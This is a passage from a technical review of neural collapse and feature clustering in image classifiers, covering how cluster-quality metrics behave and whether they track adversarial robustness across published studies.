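The results so far concern training images, but robust accuracy is measured on test images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the features of test images do not collapse in the same way. One of their examples was a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. In several settings, more collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on new ones.

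Su and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary networks and found that collapse fails even more in adversarially trained ones, which classified every attacked training image correctly but fewer than 40% of attacked test images. The matching clusters for unaltered and attacked images therefore come partly from memorising the training set.

### Clusters in the earlier layers

Researchers can compute class centres at any layer, not just the second-to-last. Su and colleagues did this for ordinary networks and found that the clusters of unaltered images become tighter from layer to layer. Attacked images were about as clustered as unaltered ones in the early layers, and the attack's effect appeared only in later layers.

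They then classified attacked images by the nearest class centre at each layer. Centres from the early layers gave about 40% accuracy on both training and test images, although the full network misclassified every attacked training image. The early layers therefore appear to be more robust than the full network.

The early layer's 40% accuracy more likely reflects what the attack targeted. PGD followed the gradient of the full network's loss, which has no term for fooling a nearest-centre rule at an early layer. An attack on that rule would instead follow the gradient of the early features' distances to the centres, which Su and colleagues did not try. The 40% is therefore akin to one network's accuracy on adversarial examples made for another, and such figures can greatly overstate robustness, as they did for prototype conformity.

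Even so, the early layers show where the damage builds up. A change can be small compared with the clusters at first but grow at every later layer. At a hypothetical factor of 1.5 per layer, it would be about 58 times larger after ten layers. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this growth. Normalisation layers, which rescale the activations to a standard range, can push two nearly identical inputs further apart at each layer, and the paper's bound on this stretching grows exponentially with depth. This fits Su and colleagues' measurements, but they didn't test the explanation.

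### When an attack leaves the clusters alone

In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made similar measurements on already robust networks. Their *clustering accuracy* is the share of test images whose features at a given layer lie nearest to the centre of the right class's training features. In ResNet-18 networks trained with adversarial training, TRADES or a related method, clustering accuracy rose with depth until it roughly matched the network's own accuracy.

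They then compared ordinary PGD with LAFEAT, an attack whose objective also uses the features of inner layers. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 38.75% under PGD and 37.05% under LAFEAT. LAFEAT was the stronger attack on all four robust networks they tried, but it reduced the clustering accuracy of the inner layers less than PGD did, and it moved the features at the last convolutional layer a shorter distance on average.

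An attack can therefore change more of the network's decisions while leaving more images near the right centres. This couldn't happen at the last layer of a fully collapsed network, because the nearest centre and the largest logit would always give the same class. In Jin and colleagues' networks, the two rules gave similar accuracy under PGD but not under LAFEAT. Ranking these attacks by how much they disrupted the clusters would put them in the wrong order.

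Jin and colleagues took this as a reason to strengthen the clusters. Their method, *sufficient adversarial training*, changes the training attack and the training loss. The attack raises the cross-entropy loss while limiting how far the inner features move, to imitate LAFEAT. The training loss gains a term for the within-class spread at the last few layers. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, without and with the method. "Weight perturbation" is adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

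| Network and base method | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with | LAFEAT, without | LAFEAT, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 38.02 | 42.52 | 37.05 | 43.08 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 43.38 | 43.69 | 42.02 | 45.35 |
| ResNet-18, weight perturbation | 47.36 | 47.64 | 46.14 | 48.95 |
| Wide network, adversarial training | 44.24 | 44.10 | 41.71 | 43.75 |
| Wide network, TRADES | 47.57 | 48.28 | 45.31 | 49.35 |
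| Wide network, weight perturbation | 50.14 | 51.44 | 48.61 | 54.70 |

The method helps in all six cases, by 1.5 to 5.5 points, even using the lower of the two results for each network. This is some of the better evidence that a cluster term can add to adversarial training, but the training attack also changed, so the gains can't be attributed to the term alone. The largest gain is also over an unusually weak baseline, as in Park and colleagues' experiments. The baseline may be weak because Jin and colleagues used no data augmentation.

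LAFEAT was stronger than AutoAttack on every baseline but weaker on five of the six networks trained with the new method. Those networks may really be robust to LAFEAT, or a network trained against an imitation of one attack may have to be tested with a different one. With a million generated training images, the method raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack from 63.46% to 63.56%. That is close to the negligible effect Park and colleagues found when they added their own term to a similar recipe.

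### What the theory covers

Much of the mathematics of neural collapse uses the *unconstrained features model*. As *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains, this model drops the layers that compute each training image's features and treats the features as free variables that training can set directly. One can then prove that the best solution is collapsed. But the model contains no pixels, so it can't describe what happens when someone changes them. Su and colleagues conclude that a theory of robust networks will probably need to go beyond this model.

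Some recent work includes the network and the data in the analysis. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, studied a three-layer network and proved that the within-class spread is small whenever the loss and its gradient are both small. If the data are well separated, training can reach this state and a vanishing test loss at the same time. For deeper networks, *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) shows, according to the summary in *CÆNL* (2026), that the best solutions of certain models are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as depth increases. These results explain why clusters form, but not how far a small change to an image can move its features.

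Theoretical studies of robustness on clustered data have had discouraging results. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) considers inputs that already form clusters with nearly unrelated centres, and proves that training a two-layer network favours solutions that generalise well but are not robust. *Feature Averaging* (2024) finds that such a network learns to use one neuron for all the clusters of the positive class and another for all those of the negative class.

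A simplified version shows why this is fragile. Suppose there are $k$ cluster centres in $d$ dimensions, each of length $\sqrt{d}$ and at right angles to the others, with half in each class. The score is the input's inner product with the sum of the positive centres, minus its inner product with the sum of the negative ones. At a positive centre the score is $d$. The direction that lowers it fastest combines all $k$ centres and has a slope of $\sqrt{kd}$, so a change of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ brings the score to zero. The nearest centre of the other class is $\sqrt{2d}$ away, and a classifier that used the nearest centre would withstand any change shorter than half that distance. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10$, a change of about 17.5 brings the score to zero, while the nearest-centre classifier withstands changes of up to about 39.2. The first number is smaller because the attack draws on many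 clusters at once, however far apart they are.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, compare networks with the most robust classifier possible. They show that the smallest change that fools a network can be only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of what the best classifier would withstand, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 1/55. They attribute this to feature compression, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more compact classes are a defence, although compression in their sense may not be the same as a small within-class spread.

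*CCAR* (2026) proposes keeping the collapse but changing its shape. It argues that natural collapse mixes information across all the dimensions of feature space, and that confining the information to separate blocks leaves quiet regions that can absorb an attack. But if each class had its own block and all the class centres had the same length, the centres would be at right angles to each other, and subtracting their mean would give exactly the neural collapse arrangement. The distances between the centres would then have the same proportions as before, so any extra robustness would have to come from a change in how $\phi$ responds to altered pixels.

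## How cluster quality is measured

Researchers have quantified clusters in feature space in many ways, such as by ratios of distances, the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and the share of images that lie nearest to the centre of their own class. Two of these metrics can rank the same two networks in opposite orders, so it helps to know what each one measures before asking whether any of them correlates with robustness.

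### Known classes and rediscovered clusters

One can ask how far apart the true classes lie. The labels then define the groups, and a score compares distances within groups to distances between them. One can also ask whether an algorithm that sees no labels would find the same groups by itself. The usual algorithm is *k-means*, which places $k$ centres so that the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Three common measures compare the resulting clusters with the labels:

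- *Purity* gives each cluster the label of the majority of its points, then counts the share of points with a matching label. It can't exceed 1. *DPM* (2023) calls it clustering accuracy, but Jin and colleagues' measure of that name is a different one, based on class centres.
- *Normalised mutual information* is the amount that a point's cluster reveals about its class, divided by the average uncertainty in the two groupings. It runs from 0 to 1.
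- The *adjusted Rand index* looks at pairs of points and counts how often both groupings put a pair together or both keep it apart. It then corrects for chance, so a perfect match scores 1 and random groupings score 0 on average. It can be negative.

If four points lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 10 and 12, k-means with $k = 2$ recovers the classes and all three measures equal 1. If an algorithm instead put the point at 0 in one cluster and the other three in another, purity would be 0.75 and normalised mutual information 0.34, but the adjusted Rand index would be 0, no better than chance. Purity is especially easy to inflate, because putting every point in its own cluster raises it to 1.

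The choice between labels and found clusters also affects scores that measure distances. *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering* (2024) compares a clustering method with an improved version on the GTSRB dataset. It reports a higher silhouette score for the original method when each method is scored on the clusters it found. The improved version scored higher with the true labels, and its clusters matched those labels much more accurately. An algorithm can put its cluster boundaries wherever it finds gaps, so a score on its own clusters tends to make the algorithm look better than it is. The cluster hypothesis is about the true classes, so the scores below all use the labels.

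### The scores and their values on four points

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced the best-known score. For an image $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other images of its class. Let $b_i$ be the average distance to the images of another class, using whichever class makes this average smallest. The silhouette of the image is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the *silhouette score* is usually the average over all images. For the point at 0, $a = 2$ and $b = 11$, so $s = 9/11 \approx 0.82$. For the point at 2, $b = 9$ and $s = 7/9 \approx 0.78$. Class B mirrors class A, so the score is about 0.80.

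Most of the other scores use class centres. Let $\mu_k$ be the centre of class $k$, $d_k$ the average distance of its features from $\mu_k$, and $v_k$ the average *squared* distance. In the example the centres are 1 and 11, and both $d_k$ and $v_k$ equal 1 for each class.

The *Davies–Bouldin index* finds the worst neighbour of each class and averages over the $C$ classes:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \max_{j \ne k}\frac{d_k + d_j}{\|\mu_k - \mu_j\|} = \frac{1 + 1}{10} = 0.2.$$

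The *Calinski–Harabasz index* compares the scatter of the centres around the overall mean $\mu_G$ with the scatter inside the classes. With $N$ images in total and $n_k$ in class $k$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k\|\mu_k - \mu_G\|^2/(C-1)}{\sum_k n_k v_k/(N-C)} = \frac{100/1}{4/2} = 50.$$

The *Fisher ratio* of two classes and their *class-distance normalised variance* contain the same information, since each determines the other:

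$$F = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{v_1 + v_2} = \frac{100}{2} = 50, \qquad V = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2} = \frac{1}{2F} = 0.01.$$

With more than two classes, one averages $V$ over all pairs.

Studies of neural collapse use a *collapse measure*:

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance of the features around their class centres, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the centres around the overall mean. The centres of $C$ classes vary in at most $C - 1$ directions, so $\Sigma_B$ usually has no ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions where the centres vary and is zero in the others. In the example, $\Sigma_W = 1$ and $\Sigma_B = 25$, which gives $0.04/2 = 0.02$.

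Finally, one can classify images by their features and count the mistakes. *Nearest-centre error* is the share of images that lie closer to a wrong class centre than to the right one. *Nearest-neighbour error* is the share whose closest other image belongs to a different class. Some researchers use more neighbours. For example, *MultiMAP*, a method for combining biological data, assigns each cell the most common type among its five nearest labelled neighbours.

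| Score | Range | Better | Four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | −1 to 1 | higher | 0.80 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 0 upwards | lower | 0.2 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 0 upwards | higher | 50 |
| Fisher ratio | 0 upwards | higher | 50 |
| Normalised variance | 0 upwards | lower | 0.01 |
| Collapse measure | 0 upwards | lower | 0.02 |
| Nearest-centre error | 0 to 1 | lower | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour error | 0 to 1 | lower | 0 |

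Measures with the same name can have different formulas. Lampel, Klein and Sager (2026), in *PROTOSEAM*, define the Fisher ratio as the total scatter between classes divided by the total scatter within them, which gives 25 on the four points. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, use a formula that gives 50, but as written it averages the variances over the feature dimensions instead of summing them. With 1,024 features, this makes the ratio 1,024 times larger. Su and colleagues don't divide the collapse measure by the number of classes, so they would get 0.04. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, omitting that division makes the measure 100 times larger.

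### What changes the scores and what doesn't

Multiplying all four points by 10 moves them to 0, 20, 100 and 120. The distances $a$, $b$ and $d$ grow by a factor of 10, and the variances and squared distances by a factor of 100. Each score is a ratio of two quantities that grow by the same factor, so none of the values in the table changes. The two error rates don't change either, because every point keeps the same nearest centre and nearest neighbour.

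A network therefore can't improve these scores just by making its features larger, but the scores don't measure how far the features move when the pixels change.

Other changes do matter. If one copies each of the four points a hundred times, the Calinski–Harabasz index rises from 50 to 9,950, because the formula multiplies the ratio of scatters by $N - C$. One can't compare its values on samples of different sizes. (The silhouette also rises, from 0.80 to 0.90, because about half of each point's classmates now lie exactly on top of it. With classes of realistic size, copying would hardly matter.)

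### Long classes and classes in several parts

If the four points gain a second coordinate, so that class A lies at $(0, 20)$ and $(2, -20)$ and class B at $(10, 20)$ and $(12, -20)$, both classes become long and thin. The vertical line halfway between their centres still separates them, and the nearest points are still 4 away from it. The feature margins of all four points are unchanged.

| Score | Original points | Long classes |
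|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 50 | 0.12 |
| Fisher ratio | 50 | 0.12 |
| Normalised variance | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| Collapse measure | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nearest-centre error | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour error | 0 | 1 |

Five of the scores go from very good to very bad, and every point's nearest neighbour now belongs to the other class. Only the collapse measure and the nearest-centre error stay the same. The new spread doesn't affect the collapse measure because the centres don't differ in that direction.

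Cross-entropy training allows this kind of spread, which doesn't harm classification. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't show that the features are close to a boundary.

Using an algorithm to find the clusters doesn't help here. With $k = 2$, k-means groups the two upper points together and the two lower points together, which gives an adjusted Rand index of −0.5. According to the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, the quantity k-means minimises is based on the assumption that clusters are convex and spread equally in all directions, and it works poorly for long ones.

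In the example, all four points in the long classes have negative silhouettes even though they are closest to their own centre, because the formula uses average distances to points, not distances to centres. This does not fit a common reading, given in *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020), that points with negative silhouettes lie closer to the centre of another cluster than to their own.

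A class can also consist of separate parts. Suppose class A lies at 0, 2, 20 and 22, and class B at 10 and 12. Both centres are then at 11. The Fisher ratio is 0, the Davies–Bouldin index divides by zero, and the nearest-centre rule gives a tie for every point, although each point's nearest neighbour is in the same class. An accurate network might produce this arrangement in an earlier layer but wouldn't in its final features, because a linear last layer couldn't separate the two classes.

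Lampel and colleagues found a milder case in ImageNet. In their network, the features of the class "hard disk" formed two clusters, one for disks built into computers and one for portable disks. By their criterion, 706 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes contained a second cluster.

That count is rough. Lampel and colleagues measured the distances of 150 images per class from the class mean, then tested whether a mixture of two normal distributions with sufficiently separated means fitted these distances. Two equal clusters on opposite sides of the mean would be at the same distance from it, so the test would miss them. It might also count a dense core with scattered outliers as two clusters. Still, if even a fraction of the 706 classes have several parts, a single centre per class is a poor summary of ImageNet features.

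### Unequal class sizes

Averaging the silhouette over images gives large classes more influence. *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas, 2024) showed this with four artificial clusters of 100 points each, two of which overlapped. The silhouette score was 0.623. Adding 5,000 points to a cluster far from the others raised the score by 41%, although the two overlapping clusters overlapped as much as before. Adding the points instead to a cluster close to its neighbours lowered the score.

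The proposed remedy is to average within each class and then average the class scores, which kept the result stable in both cases. Scikit-learn offers only the average over points, but some other packages average over clusters, so two papers can report different silhouette scores for identical features.

The two averages are the same on the standard CIFAR-10 test set because every class has 1,000 images. They can differ when researchers group attacked images by the class that the network predicts, because an untargeted attack can make these groups very unequal in size.

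Unequal cluster sizes also distort estimates of the number of clusters. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) found that when one cluster was much larger than the others, the silhouette often favoured too few clusters, such as two instead of three, because merging the small ones tended to raise the score. This doesn't affect comparisons where labels fix the classes, but it's another reason not to assume that a higher silhouette means a more accurate description of the data.

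### Many classes and one overlapping pair

An attack only has to reach one wrong class, so the closest pair of classes may matter much more than the average pair. Some of the scores hardly change with the distance between the closest pair.

Suppose that ten equally common classes have centres at equal distances from each other, and that every class spreads equally in all directions. Then move two of the centres until they are a tenth of the usual distance apart, while keeping all the other distances practically unchanged. The formulas give the following effects:

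| Score | Effect of the close pair |
|---|---|
| Fisher ratio, total scatter form | falls by about 2% |
| Calinski–Harabasz | falls by about 2% |
| Silhouette | falls by at most about a fifth |
| Davies–Bouldin | becomes 2.8 times as large |
| Normalised variance, average over pairs | becomes 3.2 times as large |
| Collapse measure | becomes about 12 times as large |

With ten classes, the total scatter between classes depends on the sum of the squared distances across all 45 pairs. If one pair's distance shrinks almost to zero, that sum falls by about 2%. The silhouette falls more because two of the ten classes lose most of their score.

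The collapse measure reacts so strongly because it inverts the scatter of the centres separately in each direction. In the direction that joins the two close centres, a distance ten times smaller contributes a hundred times as much. (If the two centres coincide exactly, however, the pseudo-inverse drops that direction altogether. The measure is then 16% *lower* than it was at the start, as if the clusters had improved.)

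Lampel and colleagues' measurements on the CIFAR-100 test set include a disagreement of this kind. They compared an ordinary network with a second one that squeezes the features into 32 dimensions, and with a third that has the same 32 dimensions but uses their own training method. That method pulls features towards learned class centres, pushes the centres apart, and trains the last layer on random points around them. The figures are averages over three training runs, using the total scatter form of the Fisher ratio:

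| Network | Fisher ratio | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin | Nearest-centre error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 512 features | 1.17 | 0.115 | 2.284 | 23.2% |
| Ordinary training, 32 features | 1.27 | 0.073 | 2.703 | 26.0% |
| Their method, 32 features | 3.71 | 0.272 | 1.311 | 22.7% |

The second network separates the classes better than the first by the Fisher ratio, but worse by each of the other three scores. Lampel and colleagues also divided the distance from each class centre to the nearest other centre by the spread of the class. The average ratio was 0.947 for the first network and 0.795 for the second, so the second network's centres are probably further apart overall but closer to their nearest neighbours.

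Their own method more than triples the ordinary network's Fisher ratio and more than doubles its silhouette, but lowers the nearest-centre error by only half a percentage point. So even on unaltered images, a cluster score can improve greatly while classification improves very little.

### High dimension

The number of features can also change a score. Suppose that two classes have centres 10 apart, and that the features of each class vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $p$ dimensions. Two images of the same class are then typically $\sqrt{2p}$ apart, and two images of different classes $\sqrt{100 + 2p}$. The silhouette score is therefore roughly

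$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2p}{100 + 2p}},$$

which is 0.38 for 32 features and 0.05 for 512. The nearest-centre rule makes fewer than one mistake in a million in both cases, because each boundary is five standard deviations from the centre. The Fisher ratio falls from 1.56 to 0.10, while the collapse measure stays at 0.02.

Small random differences in hundreds of irrelevant dimensions add up until all the distances are nearly equal. Trained features usually don't vary independently, so the effect on real networks may be much weaker. In Lampel and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary network had a higher silhouette with 512 features than the second network had with 32. But a difference in silhouette is harder to interpret when the networks have different widths.

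The usual silhouette thresholds don't account for any of this. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* reports that researchers often take a silhouette above 0.5 as evidence of clusters and one above 0.7 as strong evidence. By that standard, none of the three CIFAR-100 networks shows evidence of clusters, yet the nearest-centre rule assigns at least 74% of their test images to the correct class out of 100.

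### Using the silhouette to compare networks

Silhouettes were first used to visualize clusters. Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman (1989), in *Some silhouette-based graphics for clustering interpretation*, describe them as a graphical display based on the ratio between a cluster's tightness and its separation from other clusters. Analysts later used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters in a fixed set of points.

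Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, criticise biologists' use of the silhouette score for a different purpose. The biologists combine measurements of individual cells from several laboratories and want cells of the same type to end up together, regardless of which laboratory they came from. To compare methods for combining the data, they compute the silhouette score of each method's result, with cell types as the groups.

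Unlike in the original use, the groups come from labels, so they can have irregular shapes that no clustering algorithm would produce. The comparison is also between different feature spaces, where the silhouette is higher for compact, round groups even if their shape has no biological meaning. On bone-marrow cells, the score was almost identical for unintegrated data and data that Rautenstrauch and Ohler had integrated badly. The silhouette ranked the methods as expected on breast cells with well-separated types, while normalised mutual information and the adjusted Rand index did so throughout.

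Papers on robustness make the same two changes when they use true classes as groups and compare networks with different feature maps. Given the biological results, we can't assume that the silhouette's long record in cluster analysis carries over to image classifiers, though those results don't prove that it fails there. Switching to the adjusted Rand index doesn't fully solve the problem, since k-means gave a value of −0.5 on two perfectly separable classes. The case for the silhouette is better for two convex clusters, where *The Silhouette coefficient and the Davies-Bouldin index are more informative than Dunn* found the silhouette and Davies–Bouldin scores more informative than several alternatives, including Calinski–Harabasz.

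Rautenstrauch and Ohler's other main objection matters less here. It concerns biologists' use of the silhouette to check that cells from different laboratories have mixed, where a value near 0 counts as success. A group can get a value near 0 by overlapping with just one other group while remaining far from the rest. One overlapping class is enough for an attack, so comparing each point with the nearest other class is an advantage when the silhouette is used to study robustness.

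### What a paper needs to report

A cluster score has little meaning without the choices behind it:

- *The layer.* The depth matters, and so does whether one takes the features before or after an activation function. Lampel and colleagues avoid placing class centres straight after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, because a cluster at the edge of the permitted region can't spread equally on all sides. Su and colleagues averaged groups of activations in large layers before computing the collapse measure, because the pseudo-inverse would otherwise have been too expensive.
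- *The distance.* Euclidean distance depends on position, while cosine distance depends only on direction from the origin. In the four-point example, cosine distance is useless, since 2, 10 and 12 all lie in the same direction and 0 has no direction at all.
- *The normalisation.* Scaling all features by the same factor is harmless, but scaling each dimension separately is not. If one divides each coordinate of the long classes by its standard deviation, their silhouette rises from −0.36 to 0.14.
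- *Training or test images.* Neural collapse on the training set doesn't carry over fully to new images, so the two sets can give very different scores.
- *Unaltered or attacked images.* For attacked images, a paper needs to state the attack and the budget. It also needs to state which labels define the groups and which images define the centres.
- *Averaging and sampling.* A silhouette on 10,000 images requires about 50 million distances, so researchers often use a sample. With unequal classes, Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend sampling equally from each class.
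- *The full feature space or a two-dimensional plot.*

Sahoo and colleagues compare how well two language models separate toxic from harmless comments. They use the features of the last token, scale them to length 1 and measure separation on training data, but they don't specify the distance used for the silhouette. For features of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. Both distances rank pairs in the same order, but their averages differ, which can change the silhouette. A silhouette of 0.20 with Euclidean distance could be about 0.36 with cosine distance.

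The choice of centres can reverse a result for attacked images. Suppose an attack moves class A from 0 and 2 to 10 and 12, and class B from 10 and 12 to 0 and 2. Every score in the first table is as good as before if new centres are computed from the attacked points, grouped by their true labels. Keeping the centres of the unaltered points instead gives a nearest-centre error of 100%. Su and colleagues use new centres for the collapse measure and training-set centres for nearest-centre accuracy. Their targeted attack produced something close to this swap.

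### Why a score on a plot measures the plot

Some papers compute a cluster score from the coordinates in a two-dimensional drawing. *sciCAN* had a sensible reason to do this when comparing six methods for combining cell data. The methods produced between 20 and 128 features per cell, and comparing distances in spaces with different numbers of dimensions seemed unfair. The paper therefore reduced every result to two dimensions with UMAP, a drawing method similar to t-SNE, and computed the silhouettes there.

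If $\psi$ is the drawing method, a score computed from the drawing is the score of $\psi(\phi(x))$ instead of $\phi(x)$. The classifier doesn't use $\psi$, so its decision boundaries don't depend on the drawing. Running the drawing method again with other settings or another random start can change the score while the network stays the same. Using the same settings for every network doesn't solve this, because methods such as t-SNE and UMAP fit a new $\psi$ to each set of features and may distort one set more than another.

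Even a drawing that preserves every point's nearest neighbour can change the score a lot. If it moved the four points from 0, 2, 10 and 12 to 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1, the silhouette would rise from 0.80 to 0.99, and the normalised variance would fall from 0.01 to 0.000025, making the clusters look 400 times tighter.

Researchers can compare feature spaces of different sizes using nearest-centre or nearest-neighbour error in the full space. They compare distances only within each network's features, then compare the networks by error rate.

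## Whether cluster scores track robustness

Some papers report that networks with better cluster scores are also more robust, but they compare few networks and often use weak attacks. In one comparison that used AutoAttack, the network with the tightest clusters on unaltered images, by two measures, had zero robust accuracy.

### What the reported correlations compare

*Representation Quality Of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a strong association between adversarial attacks and a "Davies–Bouldin metric". The experiment trains a network on nine of ten classes, then shows it every image of the tenth, so the network has to divide its probabilities among the nine classes it was trained on. The paper argues that a network that has learned general features should treat all images of the omitted class alike, for example by rating every giant panda as partly bear and partly zebra. The metric is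 the spread of these probabilities around their mean, and a lower value is better.

Despite its name, the metric measures compactness but not separation, because it includes no distance between classes. It also depends on the network's confidence. Dividing all the logits by a large constant pushes every probability towards 1/9 and the spread towards zero, without changing any decision. This may be why label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, improved the metric for all eight CIFAR-10 networks.

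The correlations cover twelve undefended networks, three image datasets and five attacks, including PGD and DeepFool. They relate the metric to the average size of the change an attack made, not to robust accuracy. Each correlation seems to compare the ten classes within one network, since the p-values are consistent with ten data points.

All 60 correlations are negative, meaning that tighter classes tended to need larger changes. But only 11 have a p-value below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance, and five of those 11 come from a single network. The agreement in sign is suggestive, but the eight CIFAR-10 networks share the same ten classes, so the 60 results are far from independent.

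A second metric compares the probabilities with those of a network trained on all ten classes, and again lower is better. Its correlations are stronger, with 36 of 60 significant at the 0.05 level, but nearly all are positive, meaning that classes with worse scores needed larger changes. The first metric shows the opposite relationship, and only that result fits the paper's conclusion that better representations go with robustness. The paper also finds that several defences improve the metrics, but it reports attacks only on the undefended networks.

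*3D-ANC* compares whole networks instead of classes. It uses PointNet, a classifier for three-dimensional point clouds, on a dataset with 40 kinds of object. It measures cluster quality by the silhouette score, and robustness by average accuracy under five attacks that shift, add or delete points. The text doesn't give a correlation coefficient or the number of networks in the plot.

The accuracy figures behind the plot cover nine versions of PointNet: one undefended, seven with existing defences, and 3D-ANC. The first eight have average accuracies between 25.3% and 47.9%, while 3D-ANC averages 78.8%. A single outlier like this can produce a strong correlation. If the silhouettes of the other eight were unrelated to their accuracies, and 3D-ANC stood out as much in silhouette as it does in accuracy, the correlation over all nine would still be about 0.77.

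The 78.8% figure is doubtful. The undefended network keeps about 65% accuracy under two of the five attacks, so those two are weak, and the paper describes no adaptive attack. 3D-ANC arranges the weight vectors of its last layer in the same evenly spaced pattern as the MMC centres, and MMC's reported robustness disappeared under AutoAttack. 3D-ANC also removes outlying points from each object before classifying it. That filter alone raised the undefended network's accuracy under one attack from 1.6% to 23.6%, without changing the feature map.

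The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. On DGCNN, another point-cloud network, 3D-ANC averages 80.9% under the same five attacks, while PointCutMix, a defence that mixes points from different objects during training, averages 41.4%. Under two attacks designed to preserve an object's shape, 3D-ANC scores 31.9% and 28.4%, while PointCutMix scores 53.8% and 41.9%. A silhouette computed on unaltered objects has one value for each network, so it can't match both rankings.

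### Clusters before and after an attack

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, provide a more informative comparison, because they used AutoAttack and scored both unaltered and attacked features. Their method, Adv-DPNP, combines adversarial training with one learned prototype $c_k$ per class, which serves as both the class centre and the weight vector in the last layer. For every image and its attacked version, the loss includes

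$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi(x) - c_y\|^2.$$

A second term pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour, and a third is the divergence penalty from TRADES. Training on attacked images updates the feature map but not the prototypes, so the attacks can't shift the class centres.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with this method and compared it with an ordinary network and four adversarially trained ones. All six networks had the same architecture and training schedule. MART emphasizes misclassified images, and hypersphere embedding scales features and weights to fixed lengths.

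Their "Fisher" score is upside down compared with the usual one. It divides the spread within each class by the squared distance of the class centre from the overall mean, so lower is better. Their centre ratio divides the distance from each class centre to the nearest other centre by the average distance of the class's features from their own centre, so higher is better. They computed the attacked scores with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracies in per cent:

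| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | AutoAttack | Inverted Fisher, unaltered | Inverted Fisher, attacked | Centre ratio, unaltered | Centre ratio, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39 | 0.00 | 0.029 | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.252 |
| Adversarial training | 83.78 | 48.20 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.599 | 0.613 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28 | 47.29 | 0.139 | 0.271 | 0.332 | 1.103 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 49.00 | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.796 | 0.777 |
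| MART | 79.60 | 48.18 | 0.099 | 0.189 | 0.654 | 0.713 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 49.18 | 0.059 | 0.084 | 1.681 | 1.615 |

On unaltered images, the ordinary network has the best inverted Fisher score and the best score on a version that uses angles instead of distances (0.200, compared with 0.292 for Adv-DPNP; lower is better). Anyone who chose a network by either score would pick the one with no robust accuracy. Under attack, the ordinary network's inverted Fisher score becomes about 21 times larger, while the score for plain adversarial training roughly doubles and the score for Adv-DPNP rises by 42%. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, and it fits Su and colleagues' finding that collapsed clusters offer no protection.

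Leaving out the ordinary network doesn't make the score much more useful. TRADES has the worst inverted Fisher score on unaltered images but the second-highest robust accuracy, only 0.18 points below Adv-DPNP. A rank correlation summarises this kind of agreement. It is 1 if the networks with better scores always have higher robust accuracy, and -1 if the order is exactly reversed. The inverted Fisher scores and AutoAttack results give these values:

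| Networks compared | Unaltered features | Attacked features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five robust networks | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, with the ordinary network | −0.20 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, five robust networks | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, with the ordinary network | −0.38 | 0.49 |

Five networks are too few for firm conclusions. Even for the rank correlation of 0.70, 14 of the 120 possible orderings would give a value at least as high. The networks' robust accuracies also span only 1.89 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on CIFAR-100, so variation between training runs could change their order. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP has the best inverted Fisher score of the robust networks but only the third-highest robust accuracy, at 25.39%, compared with 25.73% for hypersphere embedding.

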